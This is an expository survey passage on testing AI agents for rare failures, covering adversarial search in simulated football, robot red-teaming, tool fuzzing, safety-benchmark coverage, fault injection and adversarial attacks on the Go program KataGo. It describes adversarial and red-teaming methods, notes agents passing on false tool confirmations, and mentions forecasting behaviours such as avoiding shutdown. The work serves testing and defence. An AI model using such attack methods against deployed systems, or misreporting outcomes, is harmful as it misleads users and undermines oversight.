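The best humanoid agents fail too rarely to provide much training data for the predictor. At one failure in 110,000 episodes, even 300,000 episodes would contain only about three. Most of the failures in the training records come from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, so the method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways.

The weak and strong agents don't have to fail equally often. Suppose the probability of failure is a product, $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the situation and $h$ on the version of the agent, $\theta$. An error in $h$ changes the estimated danger of every situation by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The predictor can therefore learn $g$ from weak agents and apply it to strong ones. Uesato and colleagues also left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed constantly.

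The assumption held well enough in driving and balancing, but the Go results suggest that it can fail. An adversary that had learned to beat an early KataGo network did poorly against later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks from different stages of training have different weaknesses.

A search guided by a weak agent's records could miss failures caused by rarely exercised rules. A weak agent fails mostly because it is generally bad at the task, so the search would focus on situations that are hard for an unskilled agent. In those records, a position where an obscure rule matters may look no more dangerous than nearby positions.

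Some recent methods avoid the assumption by learning from the agent under test. Kim and colleagues tested language models on school maths problems whose names and numbers could be changed. They began with random versions of each problem, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and made those more likely in the next round. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this procedure, the *cross-entropy method*, for their own agents because it needs too many failures to get started.

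The method worked for Kim and colleagues because the failures were concentrated. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Concentrating the tests on such values reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. On one of the problems, one model failed 2.4 times as often as another, though both were more than 99.9% accurate. A neglected rule might produce a similar cluster of failures, since they would all involve that rule.

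The method still needs some observed failures, so Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few to measure. The models failed roughly once in 1,000 to 10,000 runs, well short of the 99.999% reliability that "five nines" in the title refers to.

For robots, He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a risk score on the current agent's own successes and failures. In two of their five settings, they collect new results and repeat the process after each update to the agent. They use the score mainly to choose training situations, but they also protect against situations that it wrongly rates as safe:

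$$q(s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\kappa(s)}{\sum_{s'}\kappa(s')} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|S|}$$

Here $\kappa(s)$ comes from the risk score and $|S|$ is the number of candidate situations. The second term gives each candidate a minimum chance of selection. If all candidates are equally likely in ordinary use, no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$, so making a tenth of the choices at random would cap the weights at 10.

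A predictor can also lead testers to the same failure repeatedly. INDAGO, a testing tool from 2024, uses a predictor trained on an agent's records to evolve new situations with a high predicted risk. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) introduces INDAGO's successor, INDAGO-Nexus, which also rewards situations that differ from those already found. To count distinct failures, the researchers grouped them by the path the agent took.

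In a parking task, the new tool found a median of 7 distinct failures compared with 5 for INDAGO, although it found fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). In a driving task, it found 5.5 distinct failures compared with INDAGO's 3. On a walking humanoid, each tool found only one.

### A map of failures in simulated football

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) present MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which an agent does worse than it could and places them on a map. They tested it on TiZero, then the leading agent for the 11-a-side version of Google Research Football, a simulated football game. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system.

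Each situation is a starting position for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The map divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position. Each cell has one entry for each of the 51 *reference policies* that TiZero is compared against, so the full map has 8,160 entries. Of the reference policies, 48 are earlier versions of TiZero and three are simple programs that come with the game.

MADRID begins with random positions. It then picks a stored position, shifts the players and ball slightly at random, and plays from the new position. It replaces the position stored for the ball's new cell if TiZero's estimated regret is higher in the new one. Small changes to a difficult position often produce a harder one, so the search improves on its earlier finds. A version that drew fresh random positions each time matched MADRID at first but then fell behind.

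Nobody has a perfect team to measure regret against, so MADRID uses the reference policy:

$$\widetilde{\text{Regret}} = V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

$V$ is the average result for the first team against the second, where $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $\pi_R$ is the reference policy. A goal for the first team counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, about 4% of a full match. Suppose the reference policy scores in three of four games and the fourth has no goals, so its average is 0.75. If TiZero concedes in one of four games from the same position and the other three have no goals, its average is −0.25 and the estimated regret is 1.

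From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies overall. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a supposedly weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other games had no goals.

When the researchers then watched the worst cases, they saw TiZero often pass to teammates who were clearly *offside*. Roughly, a player in the opponents' half is offside when closer to the opponents' goal than both the ball and the second-last opponent. A pass to that player gives the opponents a free kick. From the same positions, the reference policies kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored.

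In other positions, TiZero shot into its own goal without pressure from the opponents. Its players always sprinted, and three of its defenders failed to stop a single opponent moving slowly with the ball. One of its players ran back and forth without purpose, and sometimes the whole team ran towards its own goal while the ball was near the opponents' goal.

Samvelyan and colleagues take the offside passes as a sign that TiZero did not understand the rules well. That is plausible, but they don't report how often such passes occurred or whether the rule affected TiZero's choices. Google Research Football has a setting that switches offside off, so researchers could replay the same positions without the rule. If TiZero made these passes just as often either way, the result would resemble the evidence that KataGo's network ignored the superko rule.

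If none of the reference policies handles a rule properly, TiZero's mistake produces little or no regret, so the comparison can miss it. This is a serious risk because 48 of the 51 policies are earlier versions of TiZero. A map of this kind might well have missed KataGo needlessly giving away two stones, because older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions.

Some entries are probably in the map by luck, because each regret estimate averages only four repetitions and the map keeps the highest. Each run took about 8.5 days on one graphics processor.

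The approach also applies outside games. In a 2024 thesis, Samvelyan uses a similar evolutionary search to find varied prompts that make language models respond badly, and reports that the search helped evaluate and improve Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Could these situations arise in play?

MADRID can place the players and ball anywhere, so some of its positions might never occur in a real match. A team that would never leave a striker offside has little reason to learn what to do when one is offside. Wang and colleagues raised a similar objection to the attack that added moves to Go positions.

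Victim-play shows most directly that losing positions can be reached in play. The adversary starts from the opening position and makes only legal moves, so it actually reached every losing position it finds against the victim. This also means the method requires a lot of training, because the adversary has to learn how to steer the whole game as well as how to win at the end.

Uesato and colleagues restricted the tests to a stated distribution. They took their humanoid poses from 100,000 recorded runs of a separately trained agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall. Another agent had therefore reached each pose and stayed upright afterwards. This makes the failures believable, and the weights show how much they matter in ordinary use. But the predictor can't find failures that require situations outside the recorded runs, and an adversary might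 be able to create such situations.

In MADRID, the reference policy does better than TiZero from the same position, so the position isn't hopeless, but this doesn't show that the position could arise in normal play. Some of the mistakes MADRID found are still informative. Passing to an offside teammate is wrong however the players got there, and a different opponent might lead TiZero into positions that it never reaches against itself. Developers could check whether one of these positions can arise by training an opponent to reach it from the kick-off.

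A person can usually set up a robot's starting scene directly, so the main worry is whether the task is possible. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called Q-DEG, which tests models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The search changes 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, as well as some colours.

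If a new scene contradicts the instruction, Q-DEG makes the smallest change that repairs it. For instance, if the instruction mentions a bowl next to a plate and the two are far apart, Q-DEG moves them closer. It then runs the model four times and gives the scene no credit if all four attempts fail, because the task may be impossible. The search therefore concentrates on scenes that are hard but solvable. Choosing scenes uniformly at random from the allowed range produced very few of these, with averages of 0, 29 and 179 for three models in 3,200 runs each.

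Q-DEG also improves on MADRID's map by grouping scenes according to the model's internal activity at the start of the task, rather than by a feature the researchers choose, such as the position of the ball. Scenes that look different to a person but affect the model in much the same way therefore share a cell. The map has only two dimensions, which capture about half of the variation in that activity.

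Giving no credit to scenes where all four attempts fail is poorly suited to neglected rules, because a model that has never learned a rule may fail every time. Even a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all four attempts in about 66% of cases ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). A reference policy like the one MADRID uses could help by identifying scenes that the model always fails but another agent can solve.

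## Testing tool-using agents on cases they seldom meet

A football simulator can set up any position, play it thousands of times and count the goals. Agents that issue refunds or edit a company's files are harder to test this way. The published methods for testing these agents focus on choosing a few informative tests and deciding whether the agent failed.

### What a simulator provides and a tool doesn't

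MADRID could move from difficult football positions to harder ones because it could measure small differences in TiZero's results, but tool tasks usually have no intermediate score. The agent either completes the refund or doesn't, so testers can't easily tell which of two successful runs came closer to failing.

Runs of tool-using agents also cost more. If such an agent failed as rarely as the simulated humanoid, about once in 110,000 runs, and each run cost ten cents in model fees, random testing would cost about 11,000 dollars per failure found. Many tools act on outside services that testers can't reset, and a simplified copy of a service may lack the corner cases they want to test.

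Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure, a difficulty known as the *oracle problem*. *Fuzzing*, which automatically tests a program on many generated inputs, including odd ones, works well on programs that crash when they fail, because crashes are easy to detect. In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied LangChain and two other libraries for building agents, where bugs rarely cause crashes. An ordinary error message may mean that the library has a bug or that the test used it wrongly, and a silent failure produces no message. A language model can judge such cases, but the cost limits it to tens of tests, while a fuzzer generates thousands.

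LogicHunter produces fewer and better tests for software libraries. Each test input is extreme in some way but meets the library's stated requirements, and it comes with a check for the expected behaviour. A judging model can look up documentation, read the code and run further checks before it decides whether to report a bug. LogicHunter found 40 previously unknown bugs, and developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26 of them. About 91% of the judge's bug reports were correct, compared with 29% for the best judge that worked from fixed information. These bugs were in libraries, though, and an agent's own decisions are often harder to judge.

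### Fuzzing a tool through its description

In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) tested whether tools' descriptions lead agents to use the tools correctly. They ran a well-known conventional fuzzer on an agent tool for several hours, and it produced no input that resembled real use.

ToolFuzz finds requests that make a tool report an error by working backwards from the tool's code. It identifies the format the code expects, tries many inputs in that format and keeps those that cause an error. A language model discards inputs that the tool's description already rules out and writes a natural request that should lead to one of the remaining inputs. ToolFuzz then runs the agent on the request to check whether the error occurs. In the paper's main example, a map-search tool accepts only queries shorter than 100 characters, but its description omits the limit. When a user asks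 for a long list of postal addresses, the agent passes the whole list to the tool, which rejects it.

Wrong answers are harder to detect because there are no recorded correct answers to compare them with. ToolFuzz therefore sends the agent several versions of the same request. For example, the map tool found no grocery stores near San Jose but returned ten results when the request said "supermarket". ToolFuzz flags a set of requests only if the agent's calls differ, the tool's results differ, and the agent's answer does not match the expected answer from a language model.

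The researchers tried this on 32 public LangChain tools and 35 tools of their own, 33 of which were for testing errors and two for testing wrong answers. They compared it with simply asking GPT-4o to write difficult requests:

| | ToolFuzz | GPT-4o with the description | GPT-4o with description and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests tested for errors | 3,297 | 28,824 | 20,440 |
| Distinct errors found | 41 | 38 | 42 |
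| Requests tested for wrong answers | 2,521 | 7,308 | 9,701 |
| Requests flagged | 1,156 | 124 | 178 |
| Flags that people confirmed | 622 | 11 | 15 |

ToolFuzz found about as many distinct errors with a sixth to a ninth of the requests. Its advantage was much larger for wrong answers, although 46% of its flags were false alarms. Each of the 622 confirmed flags is a request, and many of these requests are near-synonyms, so there must be fewer than 622 separate faults.

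One fault was in a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. When a user wanted cancer papers from 2020, the agent added "2020" to its search terms and got a paper from 2024. The tool's description didn't include PubMed's special format for dates. After the researchers added the format, the agent found papers from the right year.

Milev and colleagues also gave a language model the failed requests and had it rewrite the tool descriptions. A GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate on a file management test then rose from 22.2% to 33.4%. But a rewrite without the failed requests raised it to 31.9%, so most of the gain came from clearer writing. The failed requests helped more with a tool that runs terminal commands, where the agent reached 30.4% with them and at best 25.4% without them.

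ToolFuzz can miss consistent mistakes. The researchers present the comparison with an expected answer as a way to catch them, but they count a set of requests as faulty only if all three checks fail. In the heater example, every wording of the search would probably return the same first 100 customers. The calls and results would match, so ToolFuzz would not flag the incomplete list.

### Failures that need several tools

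ToolFuzz tests one tool at a time. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for security weaknesses that arise when one tool stores data and another uses it later. Even thorough tests of single tools can miss these weaknesses.

The researchers examined 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. They confirmed 365 distinct, reproducible vulnerabilities across 19 of the applications, and 302 of these (82.7%) required more than one tool. Problems that span several tools are therefore common in real applications, though the 82.7% share doesn't describe agent failures in general, because the method was built to find this kind of problem. An application with 50 tools has 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools, so its developers are unlikely to have tried them all.

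### What existing safety tests leave out

Developers often judge an agent's safety by a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such benchmarks leave out. They defined coverage in terms of rules so that it wouldn't depend on whether two situations look alike.

For each task in a benchmark, a language model writes a short rule that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour, in the form "must" or "must not". An algorithm and human reviewers reduce these to a compact set that makes the agent safe on every task in the benchmark. The researchers then generate new situations and add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. A situation is covered if the agent behaves safely in it at any stage. The *uncovered rate* is

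$$\text{UR} = \frac{\text{situations that stay unsafe after every rule}}{\text{all situations generated}}$$

A language model generates the situations by listing realistic series of tool calls and identifying where each could go wrong. An agent might pick one of several matching records without checking, use an outdated detail, or fail to confirm that an action took effect. The model then writes a setting and a user with no harmful intent for each, such as a start-up's finance chief running the payroll.

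In one case that the benchmark missed, a user wanted the agent to reply to an invoice with the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different one.

The researchers applied the method, called SafeAudit, to four environments from each of three benchmarks, with 500 situations per environment. The average uncovered rates were:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
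|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

All three are older models. On five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, Qwen3-32B averaged 39%, Gemini 3 Flash 24%, Claude 4.5 Haiku 18% and GPT-5 9%.

Such large differences between models show that the rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. The same benchmark looks less complete when an agent ignores a relevant rule than when it applies the rule broadly. Chen and colleagues credit GPT-5's low rate partly to its ability to extend rules to new cases. The rate also depends on how thoroughly testers search. When a language model wrote situations without first listing the series of calls, the average for GPT-4o-mini on Agent-SafetyBench was 26% instead of 60%.

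A second language model judged which behaviour was unsafe, and the choice of judge also affected the results. In the email environment, the uncovered rate for GPT-4o-mini was 56.4% with the usual judge and 45.8% with GPT-4.1 as judge. Both figures are far above zero, so benchmarks do seem to leave gaps, though the size of those gaps is uncertain.

### Breaking a tool on purpose

Fault injection keeps the task familiar and makes a tool misbehave. Agents often pass on the false result, but such failures can be hard to interpret.

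When the airline tool confirms a change to a reservation without making it, the agent may tell the customer that the new flight is booked. If the agent had rechecked the reservation before saying this, it ignored clear evidence; otherwise, it trusted a normal confirmation without checking. Both failures produce the same false statement, but they reveal different weaknesses and probably need different remedies.

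SSCBench, the October 2026 benchmark by He and colleagues, separates them by timing. Let $T_E$ be the step at which the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the false information, and $T_S$ the step at which it first uses the affected fact. A run can show that an agent relied on a fault despite timely evidence only if

$$T_E < T_S$$

The researchers insert a fault by changing one field in a tool's result, or by blocking an update while returning the usual confirmation. They leave the true record intact. They accept a case only if they can demonstrate a permitted series of steps that would reveal the truth before the agent uses the false information, because otherwise the test would be unfair.

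The benchmark has 30 cases for each of four faults, in simulated retail and airline services. Five models took part: two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model faced a fault only in tasks that it had first solved without one. In all there were 1,191 runs with faults, and the main results use the first run of each case:

| Fault | Where the agent could find the contradiction | Runs that relied on the false information |
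|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | In the same result | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type changed | In the same result | 89 of 150 |
| Option of an ordered item changed | In a product record | 47 of 58 |
| Update blocked but confirmed | In the reservation, on reading it again | 101 of 141 |

The agent relied on a false confirmation in 101 runs. It had seen the contradiction beforehand in 17 of them, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in the other 57. The 101 runs are therefore good evidence that agents trust confirmations, but only 17 show an agent disregarding what it had seen.

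DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread the reservation and relied on the false confirmation in all 30 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the confirmation once. Failure rates alone would not show that Luna did better by checking first.

That habit depended partly on the interface. The researchers compared 115 pairs of runs, with and without a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 76 runs with the cue and in all 115 without it. A small detail of the test can therefore change the result as much as switching models.

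In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent found out late, it no longer endorsed the false information at the end. But in 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had the evidence in time and still relied on the confirmation, it continued to endorse the false information. He and colleagues recommend reporting these stages separately, because an agent that changes its mind may not have undone what it did.

They also tested whether software could do the judging. Three people independently labelled 120 runs, and a fourth settled disagreements. The three rarely disagreed about whether an agent had relied on the fault. The automated judges were much less reliable. One language-model judge, which had a description of the fault, identified 83% of the runs that relied on false information, but it also blamed the agent in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had resisted the fault. It apparently detected that something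 was wrong but not whether the agent had been misled, so it could underrate careful agents.

### Predicting rare failures from a small sample

All of these methods look for failures that testers can produce, but an agent that passes every test may still fail once it handles millions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a few hundred or a thousand requests. Unlike importance sampling, which corrects for an unusual choice of tests, their method extrapolates beyond the range of the tests.

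A request can be risky even if it has not yet caused a failure, because a model that answers it many times may behave badly in, for example, one answer out of a thousand. The share of bad answers is the request's *elicitation probability*, $p$. The requests with the highest $p$ usually account for most of the risk, so the researchers forecast how the highest $p$ grows as the number of requests increases.

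They first convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher $p$ gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of requests that score above $\psi$ should fall roughly along a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

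with $a$ negative. Among $n$ requests, the highest score is about the level that one request in $n$ exceeds. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and the worst has 0.1%. The factor is then 3/4, and the forecast continues as follows:

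| Number of requests | $-\log_{10} p$ | Failure probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown. Using 900 requests for dangerous information, they predicted the worst result among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Across all sample sizes, the method's forecasts for these requests were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

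The main assumption is that the sample and the later requests come from the same distribution. It would fail if an adversary adapted to the agent or if customers started using the agent for something new.

Rarely exercised rules cause forecasting errors even when the distribution of requests stays the same. Suppose one request in 50,000 triggers a corner case in which the agent always fails. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of missing the corner case. Its ten highest scores would then reflect other difficulties, and the forecast for 100,000 requests might be the 2.1% in the table, but the agent would meet the corner case about twice and fail each time. The researchers acknowledge that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

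The number of runs required is another obstacle to testing tool-using agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers could read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A tool task has no single wrong answer whose probability can be read this way, so testers would have to repeat the task to estimate how often the agent fails. Repeating 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs.

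### Thirty-two combinations

If a sample is unlikely to contain an unusual case, testers can construct one. They then need to measure how thorough their tests are. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines *tool coverage* as the number of tools the tests use divided by the number available, so tests that call 3 of 10 tools score 0.30. One trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones, so the paper adds other measures, including one for the variety of inputs.

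A refund tool's behaviour might depend on five yes-or-no conditions. The order may be over 90 days old, in a foreign currency, paid partly with a gift card, or already partly refunded, and the customer may have closed their account. These conditions have $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

A typical test set for five conditions has one ordinary order and one test for each condition on its own. These six tests cover 19% of the 32 possible combinations. Any two conditions have four possible settings (both, neither, or either one alone), so the ten pairs of conditions have 40 settings in total. The six tests cover 30 of these and miss the 10 in which two unusual conditions occur together.

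Six different tests cover all 40:

| Test | Over 90 days | Foreign currency | Gift card | Earlier refund | Closed account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The table follows a construction that *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) describes for the mathematics software SageMath. Every condition is "no" in the first test. Each is "yes" in three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two conditions are both "yes" in at least one test, because two sets of three chosen from five tests must overlap. Each is also "yes" in a test where the other is "no", so every pair of conditions occurs in all four combinations of "yes" and "no".

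With $N$ tests, it is possible to cover every pair among as many as

$$k = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

yes-or-no conditions. Five tests are enough for only four conditions, so six is the minimum here, but six would also be enough for ten conditions. Eight tests can cover every pair among 35 conditions, which have over 34 billion combinations. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) notes that this is a special case, and that finding the smallest test set remains an unsolved problem in general.

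Testing every pair of settings works well for much ordinary software because few failures depend on many conditions at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) cites a review of 109 medical device recalls in which pair testing could have detected 97% of the flaws. None of the failures the paper reviewed, across several kinds of software, depended on more than six conditions. Results were more mixed on planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, where pair testing found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions when testers need strong assurance.

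Tests that cover every pair of conditions can miss failures that require three. Suppose that after 90 days the refund tool returns gift-card money to the customer's account instead of the card, and reports success even if the account is closed. The money disappears only when the order is more than 90 days old, the customer used a gift card and the account is closed. Four of the 32 combinations meet all three conditions, but none of the six tests does. The six tests include only five of the ten possible groups of three unusual conditions. Ten well-chosen tests could cover every setting of every three conditions, but with only five conditions it would be reasonable to test all 32 combinations.

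The guarantee is weaker for agents than for ordinary software for two reasons. First, an agent can behave differently each time it meets the same case. If it mishandles a combination 30% of the time, one run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and there is still a 17% chance that all five of five runs miss it. Second, failures may depend on the order of events, such as when a customer closes an account after the agent checks it but before the agent issues a refund. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, which includes most tool-using agents.

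### Rules nobody wrote down

The 32 combinations cover only the five conditions on the list. Suppose the refund tool also delays payments while the shop closes its accounts at the end of each month, and the testers don't know this. If they run all 32 tests in the middle of the month, they will report full coverage but will have tried only half of the 64 combinations that are possible with the sixth condition.

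*M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, shows that testers must choose how to define factors even when they know which conditions to test. The same changes to an image can count as one factor or as two (the kind of change and its strength), and this choice affects what the test set guarantees. The researchers judge a small test set by the failures it misses, which they can measure because they also ran the complete set. Developers who could run a complete set would seldom need a smaller one, but they could compare the two on a few tools to see whether smaller sets are good enough for the rest.

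ToolFuzz can find some unwritten rules, such as the 100-character limit, because it reads the tool's code. But many commercial tools run on another company's servers, where testers can't read the code. SafeAudit relies on a language model to generate ways a task could go wrong, and the model is unlikely to include a delay that occurs at only one shop.

Testers can look for unknown conditions by repeating the same request at different times, from different accounts and with different amounts of data. If no listed condition explains a difference in the results, the list is probably incomplete. Records of real work can also reveal missing conditions. A finance team that compares the refunds an agent reported with the payments customers received might notice that refunds are delayed at the end of the month, which nobody had thought to test.

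## What repairs have achieved

Once the finance team has noticed the month-end delay, developers can give the agent practice with delayed refunds or make the tool report the delay. Researchers have tested extra practice hardest in the game of Go, where they attacked the same program again after each repair.

### Practice from chosen positions

Developers can start practice games from situations that self-play hardly ever reaches. In 2019, David Wu tried this on the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Some early choices have effects 100 moves later, and every earlier program had analyzed the problem almost entirely incorrectly.

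Wu describes the experiment on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. KataGo trained for a week on 28 graphics processors, and about 70% of its practice games began from positions in the problem. One in six of these started at the original position, and the rest started further along, in positions from human solutions or from KataGo's own preferred lines. The other 30% were ordinary games, included to preserve its general play. KataGo was not told which moves people thought best.

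By the end, KataGo responded to differences of a single liberty in the main fights. It had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that human analysts knew, including one of the strangest, which it found only in the last few days. It also suggested new moves. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's line had White winning by one or two. It still misjudged some variations badly and needed tens of thousands of search visits to settle on the right move in others.

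Learning this one problem took more than a third of the 19 days KataGo had needed to learn the whole game from scratch on similar hardware. Wu asked at the time whether there was a remedy that needed less compute or was more general.

Hand-made starting positions also seem to have helped with the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening that strong programs used to misplay. KataGo trained on such positions. *Vision transformer*, a page on the Go attack project's website, describes a later program that trained similarly to KataGo but without these positions. The page reports that this program lost to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the flying dagger. The program won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the opening.

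Circular groups received a much smaller dose of practice. The 0.08% of KataGo's games that began from ring positions in December 2022 grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but eventually that adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues report what happened when new adversaries trained against the improved networks:

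| KataGo network | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | Not reported |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The adversary for the May 2024 network was better than the previous one, so the rising numbers don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. At 65,536 visits, the newer adversary also beat the December 2023 network more often than the previous adversary did (35% against 27%).

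That adversary took little compute to train because it started from an existing one. Its additional training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo had trained for about 18,400 such days since the ring positions were introduced, mostly on ordinary games.

The extra practice had some effect. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests it had fewer ways to win. In February 2024, Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, but the next adversary won with a longer, larger ring.

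### Why old attacks are an easy test

The 3% and the 75% are results for the same KataGo network at the same level of search. The 3% was against an adversary trained to beat an earlier network, and the 75% was against one trained to beat this network.

Let $w(\pi,\alpha)$ be the share of games that adversary $\alpha$ wins against program $\pi$. A test with an old adversary $\alpha_0$ measures $w(\pi,\alpha_0)$. An attacker who can afford an amount of training $C$ can instead aim for

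$$\max_{\alpha \in A(C)} w(\pi,\alpha)$$

where $A(C)$ contains every adversary that $C$ could produce. If $\alpha_0$ is one of them, the maximum can't be lower than the result of the first test, and it may be far higher. The old adversary depends on details of the old program, so a small change can defeat it and leave the underlying weakness in place. Changing a lock keeps out everyone who has the old key, but it doesn't make the lock harder to pick.

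Nobody can calculate this maximum for Go, so Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness as the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Each successful attack puts an upper limit on that amount. For the May 2024 network, the limit for winning 75% of games at 4,096 visits is about 9% of the computing used to train the network, including the computing used for the adversary's predecessors.

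### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer added training positions after each attack became known. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by training the program and an adversary in turn. They began with a KataGo network from mid-2022, which had not been specifically trained on rings. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved program.

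In each round, the program soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. The researchers credit this to a large training window, which still held games from every previous round. However, the program rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponents were very weak at ordinary Go.

Finding the attacks used 5,114 GPU-days over nine rounds, compared with 282 for the nine rounds of defence. Three adversaries in the later rounds made slow progress and performed poorly once the program searched 16 or more positions a move, so the program may have gained little from practising against them.

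The program had never trained against the ninth adversary, which came after the last round of defence. This adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like the other eight, it won by capturing rings. The adversaries differed mainly in the size and shape of the group inside the ring. People find all of these attacks about equally easy to answer, and can usually save the ring by capturing the group inside it in time.

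The researchers also trained a new adversary outside this series, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. The new adversary still learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train its target.

This adversary relies on *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. An opponent normally can't separate the pairs, because a move at one of the two points in the gap allows a connecting move at the other. The adversary leads the program to build a ring with several such joints and then threatens to split them. Each connecting move fills one of the ring's liberties. In a game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the program connects twice and makes its fatal mistake at move 222, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the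 next move. Throughout the game, the adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture.

At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games, but the ninth adversary's results show that the nine rounds had not made the program safe when it searched more deeply. A longer attack might also have worked, since the original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

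Another new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It began each game by passing several times. When the program had White, it could have passed in reply and won at once on White's bonus points, but one of KataGo's default settings prevented this. Changing the setting defeats the adversary. The researchers expect they would have found a different attack if they had trained with the other setting.

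The nine rounds made attacks that survive deep search harder to find, but they also weakened the network's ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the original mid-2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Wu had been less willing to give up ordinary strength, which is one reason he used so few ring positions.

### A different kind of network

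KataGo's networks were convolutional until 2026. In a convolutional network, each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. Because a ring can span much of the board, this design was an obvious possible cause of the failures. A *transformer* can combine information from any two parts of the board in a single layer.

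The transformer program that Tseng and colleagues trained by self-play was strong enough to win two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary given further training against it. The original adversary, without any training against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also beat it with a ring. The program was small by KataGo's standards, and the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

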